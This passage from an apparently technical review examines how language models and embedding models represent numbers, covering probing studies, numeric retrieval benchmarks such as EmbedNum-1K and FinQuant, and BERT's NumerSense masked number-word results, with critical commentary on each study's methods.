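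A linear probe can't recover the number accurately from this vector, even though the vector determines it exactly. The probe outputs a weighted sum of the coordinates, and any weighted sum of these four repeats every 100 numbers and rises and falls in between, so it can't match a straight line from 0 to 99. Even without noise, the best weighted sum has an RMSE of about 18, compared with 29 for always answering 49.5, so the probe gives little more than a rough estimate of the number's size.

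### The four probes

Kadlčík and colleagues compared four probes. In the formulas x is the embedding, S and B are fixed tables, and training sets everything else.

| Probe | Formula | How it arrives at an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | f(x) = a·x + b | A weighted sum of the coordinates, rounded to the nearest integer |
| Log-linear | f(x) = exp(a·x + b) − 1 | A weighted sum that estimates a logarithm, converted back and rounded |
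| Sinusoidal | f(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x) | One score for each integer; the highest score wins |
| Binary | f(x) = (W_out B)ᵀ (W_in x) | The same, with a different table |

In the sinusoidal probe, the matrix W_in compresses the embedding to 100 numbers. The table S has a row for each integer, containing sines and cosines of that integer at a series of frequencies, and W_out converts each row to 100 numbers. An integer's score is the dot product of its converted row and the compressed embedding. In the small example above, the score of a candidate m for the number n would be cos(2π(n − m)/10) + cos(2π(n − m)/100). For n = 18, the candidate 18 scores 2.00 and the next highest, 8, 17, 19 and 28, each score 1.81. The binary probe has the same structure but uses the integer's binary digits instead of sines and cosines, so it assumes the embedding is organised differently.

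The tables let the probe predict integers that were missing from its training data. Each model has exactly one embedding for 42, so testing on it means leaving 42 out of training. An ordinary classifier learns separate weights for each possible answer, so it could then never answer 42. The tables already contain a row for 42, and the W_out learned on other integers applies to it.

The researchers tested the probes on unseen integers in 20 rounds. In each round they held out 50 of the thousand integers and trained on others, so that every integer was tested once. The two table-based probes chose only among the training integers during training, but among all thousand in the test. Only exact answers counted, which is a much stricter measure than RMSE, by which an answer of 430 for 431 is nearly perfect.

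A probe of this kind could fit almost any training data. For a small model such as Llama 3 1B, W_in alone has about 200,000 weights, and there are fewer than a thousand examples. So the researchers ran the same procedure on random vectors, and on the real embeddings after shuffling them among the integers. Accuracy was 0 in both cases. Shuffling changes only which number each vector is paired with, so the correct predictions on the real embeddings must depend on a regular relation between vector and number.

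The digits of the input can't explain this result either, though they could explain the result from the untrained character network of 2019. Like GloVe, these models have a single vector for 431, and the probe uses that vector before any layer has processed it.

### How exact the values are

The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate of the four. It decoded the numbers almost perfectly in Llama 3, Phi 4 and most OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters. For Llama 3 1B it missed only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%.

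Kadlčík and colleagues say this contradicts *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), which used linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from a model's hidden vectors. The two findings conflict less than it seems, because a vector can have a clear linear trend in magnitude while a linear probe almost never recovers the exact value. The linear probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* explained more than 99.8% of the variance in the logarithm on artificial prompts. If the numbers were spread evenly from 1 to 999, this would still leave a typical error of about 4.5%. The estimate for 500 would fall between 478 and 523 two times out of three, and would round to exactly 500 about one time in fifty. The regression may also have been at a disadvantage in the 2025 test, because the embeddings of Llama 3 1B have 2,048 coordinates, more than the number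 of training examples. A linear fit with that many free parameters often does badly on new cases.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its number embeddings showed little wave-like regularity, and the sinusoidal probe decoded them poorly. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Either its embeddings hold the values in a form that none of the four probes fits, or its layers compute them later. Kadlčík and colleagues cite this case as a reason to doubt that findings about wave-like embeddings generalize to all models.

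### Misread embeddings and wrong sums

If some embeddings are faulty, models should make more arithmetic errors with those numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues gave the models additions of two numbers below 500 and subtractions of numbers below 1,000, with no worked examples in the prompt. They counted how many wrong answers involved at least one number that the sinusoidal probe had decoded incorrectly.

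| Model | Addition errors | Of these, with a misread number | Subtraction errors | Of these, with a misread number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

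According to the abstract, the precision of the embeddings explains a large portion of the errors. At best, this is true only of the OLMo models. Even for them, a share like 39% means little without knowing what fraction of all sums involve a misread number, which the paper doesn't report.

For Llama 3 1B, the connection between misread numbers and arithmetic errors can be worked out, assuming that the misread numbers were the four listed above. Only one of them, 4, occurs in the additions. It appears in 0.4% of the pairs but 4.6% of the errors, so sums with 4 went wrong about eleven times as often as their share of the pairs would suggest. Three of them, 4, 977 and 999, occur in the subtractions. They appear in 0.6% of the problems and 0.39% of the errors, so there is no sign of a connection there.

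The researchers also tried to repair the four embeddings. They kept the trained probe fixed and adjusted the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 until the probe read them correctly, then put them back into Llama 3 1B. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions with one of the four as an input or as the answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. Only the embeddings changed, so this is causal evidence that they contribute to the errors, but it comes from four numbers in one model, and about three quarters of the addition errors remained. The paper calls the scale of the experiment anecdotal.

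Zhou and colleagues found stronger evidence that good embeddings help. They trained GPT-2-small on addition from random initial weights, and it got 54% of new sums right. With pretrained token embeddings, kept fixed, and everything else still initialized randomly, it got 100% right in all five runs.

### Other models, sentences and layers

*Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by much the same team. They first compared the number embeddings of eight models. Embeddings from different models can't be compared coordinate by coordinate, so they computed the similarity of every pair of numbers within each model, then correlated these similarities across models. The correlations were higher than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens, though the Phi models were somewhat less similar to the rest.

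They also ranked the waves in each model's embeddings by strength, and all eight models had the same 63 strongest waves. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest cut-off at which agreement was still perfect, so the result is less striking than it sounds. Beyond about 250 waves, the models' rankings agreed more for random tokens than for numbers. Because of hardware limits, the study also left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, the known exception.

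Štefánik and colleagues then probed the vectors inside the models. They collected texts with many numbers (maths word problems, dates, medical codes and recipes) and replaced the numbers with integers drawn evenly from the vocabulary. A recipe might then call for 731 eggs, so the surrounding words gave no hint of the value. They trained a separate sinusoidal probe for each layer and tested it on 100 numbers it had not seen. Across six models, most probes exceeded 90% accuracy, and all but three exceeded 70%. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. The test shows that a number's value survives being processed within a sentence, but not that the model treats 731 as an absurd number of eggs.

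Probes trained on these sentences also worked on bare sums, while probes trained on sums did much worse on sentences.

The representation changed little from layer to layer. A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3 1B worked well on nearby layers. In three models, probes trained on all layers but one decoded the held-out layer with 95% to 100% accuracy when it was a middle layer.

The results on long numbers are the most relevant to BERT. Llama 3 splits these numbers into blocks of up to three digits, so they have no single embedding, just as 799 has none in BERT. Štefánik and colleagues found that the vector of the latest block also encodes the blocks before it. Their probe recovered the immediately preceding block with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three blocks and was close to zero for the fifth block back. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool for reading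 hidden vectors, recovered only about half of the preceding blocks and nothing beyond two positions, so here too the amount of information found depended on the tool.

Finally, when models miscalculated, the researchers shifted their hidden vectors towards one that the probe decodes as the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors, at the best layer and strength of shift. The researchers had to supply the correct answer, but the experiment shows that the later layers use the pattern that the probe decodes.

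The probe itself causes some errors. Štefánik and colleagues also applied an improved version to days of the week and months, and all its errors fell on the first item of the list. When they reversed the list, the error moved to the new first item. They suspect that the probe cannot handle the value zero properly. The earlier probe's misreading of 0 in Llama 3 1B may also be a fault of the probe rather than the embedding.

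### An ordered number line in BERT

All the models in these two studies are decoders. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, included BERT, but they measured similarity and did not recover values. They placed the numbers from 1 to 9, both as digits and as words, in sentences about quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, order, arithmetic, and properties such as being odd or prime. They then took each number's contextual vector from a layer three quarters of the way up the model.

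They looked for three effects known from experiments on people, who are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when

- the numbers are further apart, so 1 and 9 is easier than 1 and 2 (the distance effect);
- the numbers are small, for the same distance, so 1 and 2 is easier than 8 and 9 (the size effect);
- the ratio of the larger to the smaller is greater (the ratio effect).

Psychologists explain all three by a mental number line on which larger numbers lie closer together. Hu and colleagues used cosine similarity in place of reaction time, on the reasoning that numbers that are hard to tell apart should have similar vectors. BERT's vectors showed all three effects. The fits for distance and ratio were nearly perfect, and the size effect held in every kind of sentence they analysed, which it did not in Qwen2.5-Math, a newer decoder trained on mathematical text. (They left the odd-number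 and prime-number sentences out of this analysis because the vectors there had a different structure.)

The arrangement of the nine numbers also stayed nearly the same from one kind of sentence to another. When one set of vectors was rotated, shifted and scaled to fit another, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the numbers were shuffled. Digits and number words occupied separate regions in BERT, each with its own ordered arrangement. This fits the earlier result that, in static embeddings, "3" and "three" were mostly no more alike than random vectors.

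The similarity between neighbouring numbers may come partly from the test sentences. BERT reads the words on both sides, and many of the sentences contain a second, neighbouring number, as in "The number after two is three." The vector for "three" will therefore carry some information about "two", which would make neighbours similar even if BERT had no number line. The quantity sentences avoid this problem, and the three effects largely held across the different tasks, so it probably doesn't account for everything. But the numbers from 1 to 9 are the easiest case, because they are frequent and BERT has a token for each. The smooth decline in similarity over these nine numbers doesn't show how BERT represents a number like 4,731.

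### What carries over to BERT

Probes like those of 2019 would also have made Llama 3's embeddings look imprecise, so the 2019 results may understate how exactly BERT's vectors encode numbers. No published study appears to have applied a sinusoidal probe to BERT, so this remains a conjecture.

There is some reason to expect waves in BERT, although Fu and colleagues did not examine it. They found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they did examine, including GloVe and FastText, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, which is high for round numbers. But their altered training texts showed that a wave doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainder. An LSTM that they trained on the same text as a transformer had a stronger wave of period 10, yet a linear probe could not read the last digit from its embeddings, because other differences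 between the vectors obscured the wave. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the last digit with the transformer's embeddings and 29 with word2vec embeddings trained on the same text. Their transformers learned by predicting the next token, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would do on a model trained to fill gaps.

BERT's vocabulary is a bigger obstacle. Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 have a token for every integer below 1,000, which gives the probe a complete, evenly spaced series to learn from. BERT has tokens for only about a quarter of the three-digit strings, and those are the common ones. If many of them are round numbers, a wave of period 10 could partly reflect which numbers are in the vocabulary. A fair test could start with the numbers below 100, where the 2019 probe's error of about 3 leaves room for a better probe to show whether the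 embeddings contained the exact values all along.

For the numbers that BERT splits, the test would have to use the contextual vectors, as Štefánik and colleagues did for long numbers in Llama 3. Their 99% accuracy in recovering the preceding block shows that a transformer can gather the parts of a number in one vector. But Llama splits numbers into regular blocks, while BERT may split two neighbouring numbers at different points, so its layers would have to learn many more ways of combining the pieces.

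## Numbers inside sentence embeddings: retrieval and measurement tests

Most of the experiments so far use a probe to read numbers from the vectors of single tokens. Search systems built on BERT-style models often store one vector for each sentence and rank texts by comparing those vectors directly. In such a system, a number's value affects the ranking only if it changes how similar two vectors are.

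### From a sentence to a ranking

BERT outputs one vector per token, and the most common way to get a single vector for a sentence is to average them. Storing one vector per sentence makes comparing sentences much faster. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs of the network, or 65 hours, if BERT reads each pair together. If BERT reads each sentence once and the system stores its vector, the job takes about five seconds.

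The system compares vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing by the two lengths makes the result depend only on the vectors' directions. Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. To answer a query, the system computes this value for every stored sentence and returns the sentence with the highest one.

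Plain BERT embeddings are poor at measuring sentence similarity. Reimers and Gurevych tested them on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The cosines between averaged BERT vectors correlated with the ratings at 54.8, where 100 is perfect, while averaged GloVe vectors reached 61.3. Further training on about a million sentence pairs, labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, raised BERT's correlation to 74.9. Most later embedding models learn by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes the others apart.

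A number is a small part of a sentence. If two twelve-token sentences differ in one number, and only that token's vector changes, the average moves by a twelfth of the change. (In practice the other vectors change somewhat too.)

How well embeddings represent numbers matters because people search for quantities. In *NumColBERT*, Fujimaki and Kato (2026) give the example of searching clinical reports for patients whose blood pressure fell by more than 20 mmHg. Many chatbots also answer from passages that a search system finds, and even a chatbot that compares numbers perfectly can't use a passage that the search missed.

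### EmbedNum-1K

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* introduced EmbedNum-1K, a test of this ability. One item asks who owns over 15% of a company. The two candidate answers are that investor Alice owns a 20% stake and that she owns a 5% stake. A model gets the item right if the question's vector is closer to the 20% answer's vector than to the 5% answer's. Guessing scores 50% because there are two candidates.

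The researchers started from 4,966 finance questions, each paired with a database query, and kept the 545 whose query had a greater-than or less-than sign, exactly one number and no dates. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 then wrote mirrored versions, so that "above 200" became "below 200". For each question, it also wrote a right and a wrong answer that differed only in the number. The final set has 1,000 questions, balanced between "above" and "below", with whole numbers from 1 to 999. Seventeen variants of the set use other ways of writing the numbers.

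The 13 models included five encoders, such as RoBERTa and a version of BERT, and six models built on large language models. The other two were commercial. Mean accuracy over all models and formats was 54%. The encoders averaged 51% and the models built on large language models 56%. This table gives the averages by format, in per cent:

| Format | Example | All 13 models | Encoders | Built on large language models |
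| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 1 to 999 | 235 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| One digit | 8 | 55.9 | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| Two digits | 77 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Three digits | 719 | 50.6 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Four digits with comma | 3,035 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| One to four decimal places | 8.3 to 8.7713 | 50.8–51.5 | 50.1–51.0 | 51.0–51.7 |
| One digit divided by 10 | 0.8 | 61.6 | 52.1 | 68.4 |
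| Divided by 100 | 0.08 | 58.3 | 51.2 | 63.9 |
| Divided by 1,000 | 0.008 | 56.3 | 52.4 | 59.6 |
| One digit times 10 | 80 | 54.9 | 51.8 | 57.2 |
| Times 100 | 800 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Times 1,000 | 8000 | 50.5 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| With the word "percentage" | 8 percentage | 60.6 | 52.6 | 66.6 |
| With the percent sign | 8% | 59.7 | 52.9 | 64.7 |

The encoders stayed near chance in every format. With 1,000 questions, a model that guesses will usually score between 47% and 53%. Only 12 of the encoders' 90 scores were above that range, and the highest was 55.2%. The larger models did clearly better on short numbers, and NV-Embed-v2 had the highest score of any model, 74.2%, on numbers like 0.8.

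The researchers report that accuracy falls as the number of significant figures rises, and compare this to the effort people need to process long numbers. Significant figures can't be the whole explanation, because 8, 80, 800 and 8000 all have one, yet accuracy on them fell steadily from 55.9% to 50.5%. Each added zero also lowered accuracy on the small decimals. The comparison between 8 and 3 is the same as between 8000 and 3000, so the models were sensitive to how the number is written.

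The paper also emphasizes that models treat 8% and 0.08 differently. Average scores for the two formats differ by only 1.4 points, but the gaps for individual models are much larger and go in both directions. Fin-E5 scored 67.9% with the percent sign and 58.4% with the decimal, while gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 57.4% and 63.9%. Fin-E5, a version of another tested model with extra training on financial text, had no clear advantage over the original.

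Tokenization probably contributes to these failures, since longer numbers break into more pieces. But writing the numbers as words, which are mostly in the vocabulary, improved no model by more than about three points.

### "Above" and "below" get the same answer

The right answer is always the larger of the two numbers in an "above" question and the smaller in a "below" question. A model could therefore score 100% by following this rule, without using the threshold.

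Most models chose the larger number about as often for "below" questions as for "above" questions. On the original set, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct chose it for 67% of the "above" questions, where it was correct, and 65% of the "below" questions, where it was wrong. Averaged over the 13 models, the figures were 59% and 56%. Jia and Liang called this overstability.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* presents the difference between greater-than and less-than scores as a weakness on less-than questions. A general preference for larger numbers explains it better, because it would raise the greater-than score by as much as it lowers the less-than score. Having the models rank 100 answers instead of two made little difference. Only 53% of the best model's top five answers were correct, where chance is 50%.

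The rest of the sentence may obscure the number. The researchers wrote a thousand sentences about a shareholder that differed only in the size of the holding, from 1 to 1,000, and embedded them with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The similarities between neighbouring sentences clustered close to 1. They then shortened the questions to the form "Which number is above 200?", with "220" and "180" as answers. Several of the models built on large language models improved, the best to 57%, but none of the encoders gained more than about a point, so context can't be what held the encoders back.

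### Lengths, masses, volumes and times

EmbedNum-1K tests comparison with a threshold, which is different from closeness in value. In the item about a ratio above 200, the answers 220 and 180 are equally far from 200, so a model whose similarities followed numerical distance perfectly would have to guess. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested closeness by embedding short phrases such as "5 meters" with 24 models and checking whether similarity fell as the physical difference grew.

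They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items. For every pair of items, one checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Opitz and Michail multiply it by 100. Suppose the starting phrase is "2 meters" and the others are 2.5, 3 and 7 meters. The correct order, nearest first, is 2.5, 3, 7. If ranking by embedding similarity gives 2.5, 7, 3, two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, or 33 on their scale.

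The 24 models averaged 35.8, so a typical model did about as well as in this example. It ordered 68% of pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The best, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scored 50.3, or 75% of pairs. The tests covered metres, kilograms, litres and seconds, with values from 0 to 10, from 0 to 1,000 and up to 100,000, as well as negative numbers and scientific notation. Scores were similar across the four units, from 34.4 for kilograms to 37.0 for seconds. Size didn't help. The three versions of Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, scored 38.4, 39.5 and 37.2.

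In the two models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely, 2.5 metres was more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, and the same error occurred with kilograms, litres and seconds. The phrases with 2.5 and 7.5 share more characters than those with 2.5 and 3. Equivalent measurements such as "1 meter" and "100 centimeters" should have a similarity close to 1 at every scale, but this did not hold for any of the conversions they tried.

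To test the influence of spelling, they drew 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. They compared the similarity of each pair of embeddings with the numerical distance and with the Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other. They also counted edits between the strings' tokens. In 19 of the 24 models, embedding similarity followed the text more closely than the value. For EmbeddingGemma, the correlation was 51.6 with the characters and 3.3 with the value.

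The decimals had five places, which makes this test somewhat unfair, since most of the characters in a number like 437.20518 hardly affect its size. For pairs of whole numbers, the correlation with value was higher, but the correlation with characters was still stronger in all 24 models.

These results also weaken the idea that encoders are worse than models built on large language models. The top three models here were all BERT-style encoders, and the averages of the two groups were close, at 35.3 and 37.2. The EmbedNum-1K comparison does not separate the effect of architecture from those of size and training, because its encoder group included RoBERTa, which was not originally trained to compare sentences, and the other models were many times larger.

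### What a probe reads and what similarity reflects

The 2019 tests of static embeddings showed that a vector can hold a number's value even when its similarities to other vectors do not follow that value. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* also trained a linear probe on 70% of the answers to predict the number in each answer from its vector, and tested it on the rest. It reports that the probe worked better on encoders, although encoders did worse at retrieval, and questions whether probes predict useful numeracy at all.

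The reported scores don't support the part about encoders. They are adjusted R² values. R² is the share of the variation in the numbers that the probe explains, and the adjustment penalizes probes that use many coordinates:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) · (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of test answers and p is the number of coordinates in the vector. A valid score can't exceed 1, but all 13 published scores do, ranging from 1.01 to 4.98. This happens when p is larger than n, because the last bracket is then negative and a worse fit gets a higher score.

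Reversing the formula gives the plain R², assuming that the test set had 300 answers. The version of BERT, the best encoder, then has an R² of about 0.80, and RoBERTa has 0.61. MiniLM and the finance encoder fall below zero, which means the probe did worse than always answering with the average. The six models built on large language models score between roughly 0.67 and 0.87, so they were probably easier to probe as well as better at retrieval.

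The gap between the probe and similarity results remains. By the same calculation, the probe explained about 87% of the variation for e5-mistral-7b-instruct, which scored 51.5% on the original questions.

Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, embedded bare numbers with commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. For decimals between 0 and 1, a linear probe recovered the values from the embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95. But the first principal component, the direction along which the embeddings vary most, accounted for only 3% to 29% of the variation. Most of the differences between the embeddings therefore had nothing to do with size, yet they all affect cosine similarity. When the researchers added negative numbers, the first principal component separated negative from positive numbers instead of ordering them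 by value.

For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, an R² of 0.95 still leaves a typical error of about 0.065, small enough to tell 0.2 from 0.8 but not 0.50 from 0.55.

Opitz and Michail tried to close the gap by training a linear model to weight each embedding coordinate separately. The model used the absolute difference in each coordinate between two phrases to predict their physical distance. Averaged over the embedding models, tau on unseen pairs rose from 33.4 to 36.4. The largest gain was 12 points, several embedding models got worse, and none exceeded 52. They conclude that poor calibration of the similarity function is not the main problem.

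This method can miss a value that an ordinary linear probe would find. Suppose a vector has two coordinates and the number is the first minus the second. Then (5, 2) and (8, 5) both stand for 3, and (8, −1) stands for 9. The absolute coordinate differences between (5, 2) and each of the other two vectors are 3 and 3, so no weighting of them can separate the pair with equal numbers from the pair whose numbers differ by 6. The small gain therefore rules out a simple reweighting of the cosine, but it doesn't show that the vectors lack the values.

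### Real sentences, and training on numbers

A language model wrote the answers in EmbedNum-1K, and the researchers acknowledge that synthetic text may not reflect how numbers appear in practice. Almasian, Bruseva and Gertz (2024) had already tested search on real text in *Numbers Matter! Bringing Quantity-awareness to Retrieval Systems*. Their FinQuant benchmark has about 306,000 sentences from news articles and 420 handwritten queries with a condition such as "above", "below" or "equal to". MedQuant is a similar benchmark for medical records, with noisier data.

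The systems were scored by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more relevant sentences appear near the top of the first ten results. On FinQuant, a commercial embedding model from Cohere scored 0.19, while a plain keyword search that discarded sentences with the wrong numbers scored 0.25. These scores also reflect failures to find the right topic, so they aren't comparable with the 54% on EmbedNum-1K. But "above" and "below" queries scored almost 20 points lower than "equal to" queries, which a system can often answer by matching the text, so the weakness with comparisons isn't limited to synthetic questions.

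A stronger objection is that nobody trained these models to respect numerical distance. Opitz and Michail themselves suspect that the training objective is the cause, and add that similarity of spelling is often useful, as with version numbers, dates and product codes. Almasian and colleagues tested whether the problem came from a lack of suitable training data or from the architecture. They used ColBERT, a search model built on BERT that keeps one vector per token and adds up the best match for each query token. Further training on automatically generated number queries raised its FinQuant score from 0.27 to 0.44.

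That result supports the objection, but another training method gave mixed results. The researchers added sentences whose number they had changed so that it met or broke the condition, which should have been the most direct way to teach the model to compare values. This helped when used alone but slightly lowered the score when combined with their other methods, and they suspect that the model's representation of numbers interferes. A system with no extra training scored 0.56, higher than the trained ColBERT. It extracted the quantities with a separate program and compared them by formula.

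Fujimaki and Kato came closer to teaching a model the comparison itself. In their tests, ColBERT scored 0.30 off the shelf and 0.50 after training on 2.4 million examples, some with altered values. They then added a component that gives number tokens more weight in the score, and extra training objectives for quantities. These changes raised the score to 0.59, level with the best specialised system. Part of the gain may come from units, because the most helpful new objective worked at least as well when it grouped sentences only by unit as when it grouped them by whether the number met the condition. The model still did worse than the specialised system on "below" queries.

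Training only on FinQuant lowered the model's score on an ordinary web-search benchmark to 0.268, from 0.376 for the original ColBERT. Adding web-search examples to the training raised that score to 0.356 and hardly changed the score on FinQuant.

These experiments show that training can make BERT-based search more sensitive to quantities, but ColBERT can match a number in the query directly with one in the text. Neither study trained a model like those in EmbedNum-1K, which encode the number, its unit and the rest of the sentence in one dense vector.

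## BERT tested directly: masked number words and sentence pairs

Researchers can test BERT directly, as well as by applying probes and similarity scores to its vectors. BERT learns to fill gaps in sentences during training, and with some further training it can classify how two sentences relate. In 2019 and 2020, several groups gave BERT and related models number problems in these two forms, without adding any component for arithmetic.

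### Filling in a number word

*Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced NumerSense, a set of 3,145 English sentences with a missing number word, such as "A bird usually has ___ legs". The title refers to the answer "four" from BERT-large, the larger version of BERT.

The researchers took sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of everyday facts, and kept those that contained "no", "zero" or a word from "one" to "ten". They removed false or unclear sentences by hand, which left 1,131. About a third concern everyday objects, and others cover biology, geometry, units of measurement and geography. The number word in each sentence is masked, and a model ranks the twelve number words by the probability it assigns to each. It scores a point if the right word comes first. A random guess is right 8% of the time.

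While building the set, the researchers noticed that one extra adjective could change BERT's answer. BERT correctly put "four" in a gap before "wheels", but switched to "two" when they inserted "round". They therefore made edited versions of the sentences by adding adjectives, with candidates from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge that includes facts such as "wheels are round". Annotators chose or adjusted the adjectives so that every sentence stayed true and natural. The full set contains the 1,131 original sentences and 2,014 edited ones.

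The paper gives scores for the originals and for the full set, and the scores for the edited sentences alone follow by subtraction. All figures are percentages of gaps filled correctly:

| Model | Originals | Edited sentences only | Full set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 32.0 | 21 | 25.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 36.0 | 24 | 28.4 |
| BERT-large | 37.6 | 21 | 27.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 45.9 | 30 | 35.7 |
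| BERT-large, trained further | 50.0 | 40 | 43.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained further | 54.1 | 44 | 47.5 |

People filled 89.7% of the original gaps correctly from memory and 96.3% with access to Wikipedia. The paper's abstract compares the 96.3% with RoBERTa's 54.1%, but 89.7% is the fairer figure because the models couldn't look anything up. On the full set, people working from memory scored 88.3%.

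Lin and colleagues did the further training on 10,492 similar sentences from another collection of general statements. It raised BERT-large's score on the originals by 12 points, but the share of gaps for which the right word was among the model's top three fell slightly, from 76.8% to 74.9%. The training seems mostly to have moved right answers from second or third place to first, rather than adding facts that the model lacked.

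Some of the drop in scores from the original to the edited sentences could come from harder sentences having more edited versions, because the scores are averages over whole sets and a sentence with several versions counts several times. This probably explains little of the drop, since people's scores barely changed.

### Why birds get four legs

To find out where the wrong answers came from, Lin and colleagues replaced "bird" with each of 1,000 random words in turn, which removed any useful information about the subject of the sentence. They then averaged the probabilities that the models gave each candidate word for the gap.

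| Noun after the gap | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| legs | four 39.3%, two 18.3%, three 10.1% | four 20.8%, two 9.0%, three 8.1% |
| wheels | four 25.3%, two 14.1%, three 5.1% | four 9.2%, two 7.8%, three 4.6% |
| sides | two 28.3%, three 12.9%, four 12.9% | two 16.6%, no 2.9%, three 2.3% |

The models favour the number word that probably occurs most often with the noun in text. Their preferred answer changes with the noun, so they are not simply choosing the most common number word overall. This is a reasonable default for an unknown animal or piece of furniture, but the models wrongly keep it when the subject is a bird. The edited sentences suggest that even a correct "four" can depend on the exact words around the gap.

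Lin and colleagues conclude from RoBERTa's lower percentages that it is less biased than BERT. But these percentages are shares of the whole vocabulary, so RoBERTa's may be lower only because it gave more probability to words that aren't numbers. Relative to the runner-up, its preference for "four" legs is about as strong as BERT's (2.3 to 1 for RoBERTa, 2.1 to 1 for BERT), and its preference for "two" sides is much stronger.

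NumerSense mainly tests whether a model remembers facts. Only 7.3% of its sentences involve mathematics, such as working out that someone who is nine now will be ten next year. A model could know the order of the numbers and still not know how many legs an ant has. A low score is therefore weak evidence of poor arithmetic, but the effect of adding a harmless adjective is evidence of the kind of pattern matching that can also produce wrong answers in arithmetic.

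### Later scores on NumerSense

Larger models soon did better. INK Lab, the group behind NumerSense, maintains a leaderboard for the full set. Its January 2021 entry for T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, is 64.1%. T5 also learned by restoring missing text, and it reached this score without training on similar sentences.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, raised the score to 72.5%. They had GPT-3 write up to twenty general statements for each sentence, put the statements before the sentence one at a time, and kept T5's most confident answer. For "the word children means ___ or more kids", T5 first chose "one", but chose "two" after the statement "The word child means one kid". Sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts brought the score only to 65.1%. Although GPT-3's statements helped T5,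 GPT-3 scored lower than T5 when answering directly, with 60.5% against 67.5% on a smaller development set.

The format of the question made a large difference. *Crystal* (2023) trained the same T5-11B on ten sets of multiple-choice questions that did not include NumerSense. The model then got 30.5% of the NumerSense development questions right, compared with 67.5% when Liu and colleagues had T5 fill the gap. A method that also trained the model to write down relevant knowledge before answering reached 41.5%. A low score on NumerSense can thus come from the way a model has to answer as well as from missing knowledge.

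The leaderboard's last dated entry is from September 2021, but similar tests followed on newer models. O'Brien (2024), in *Prompting Numerical Commonsense Reasoning across Languages*, translated NumerSense sentences into Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Multilingual relatives of BERT did poorly until they had further training. The decoder models LLaMA 2 and Mistral did considerably better when they were first asked for relevant knowledge.

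Panas, Seth and Belle (2024), in *Can Large Language Models put 2 and 2 together?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 280 facts of the same type, many of which had the answer zero. When asked how many there were of a part that unicycles, bicycles and tricycles all lack, GPT-3.5 tended to answer 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Its default number came from the subject, whereas BERT's came from the noun after the gap. The researchers suggest that people rarely write down what a thing lacks, so the training text offers little help with zero.

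They then asked for comparisons, such as whether a sparrow has more legs than a tricycle has wheels, fewer, or the same number. With its best prompt, GPT-4 gave the right relation in 58.5% of 6,003 cases; always giving the most common answer would have scored 37%. That prompt had "than" right after the gap, and neither model ever answered "same" to it, so grammar partly determined the answers. Panas and colleagues conclude that such models do not reason at all, but tests of two since-superseded models in one format can't establish that.

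### Judging whether one sentence follows from another

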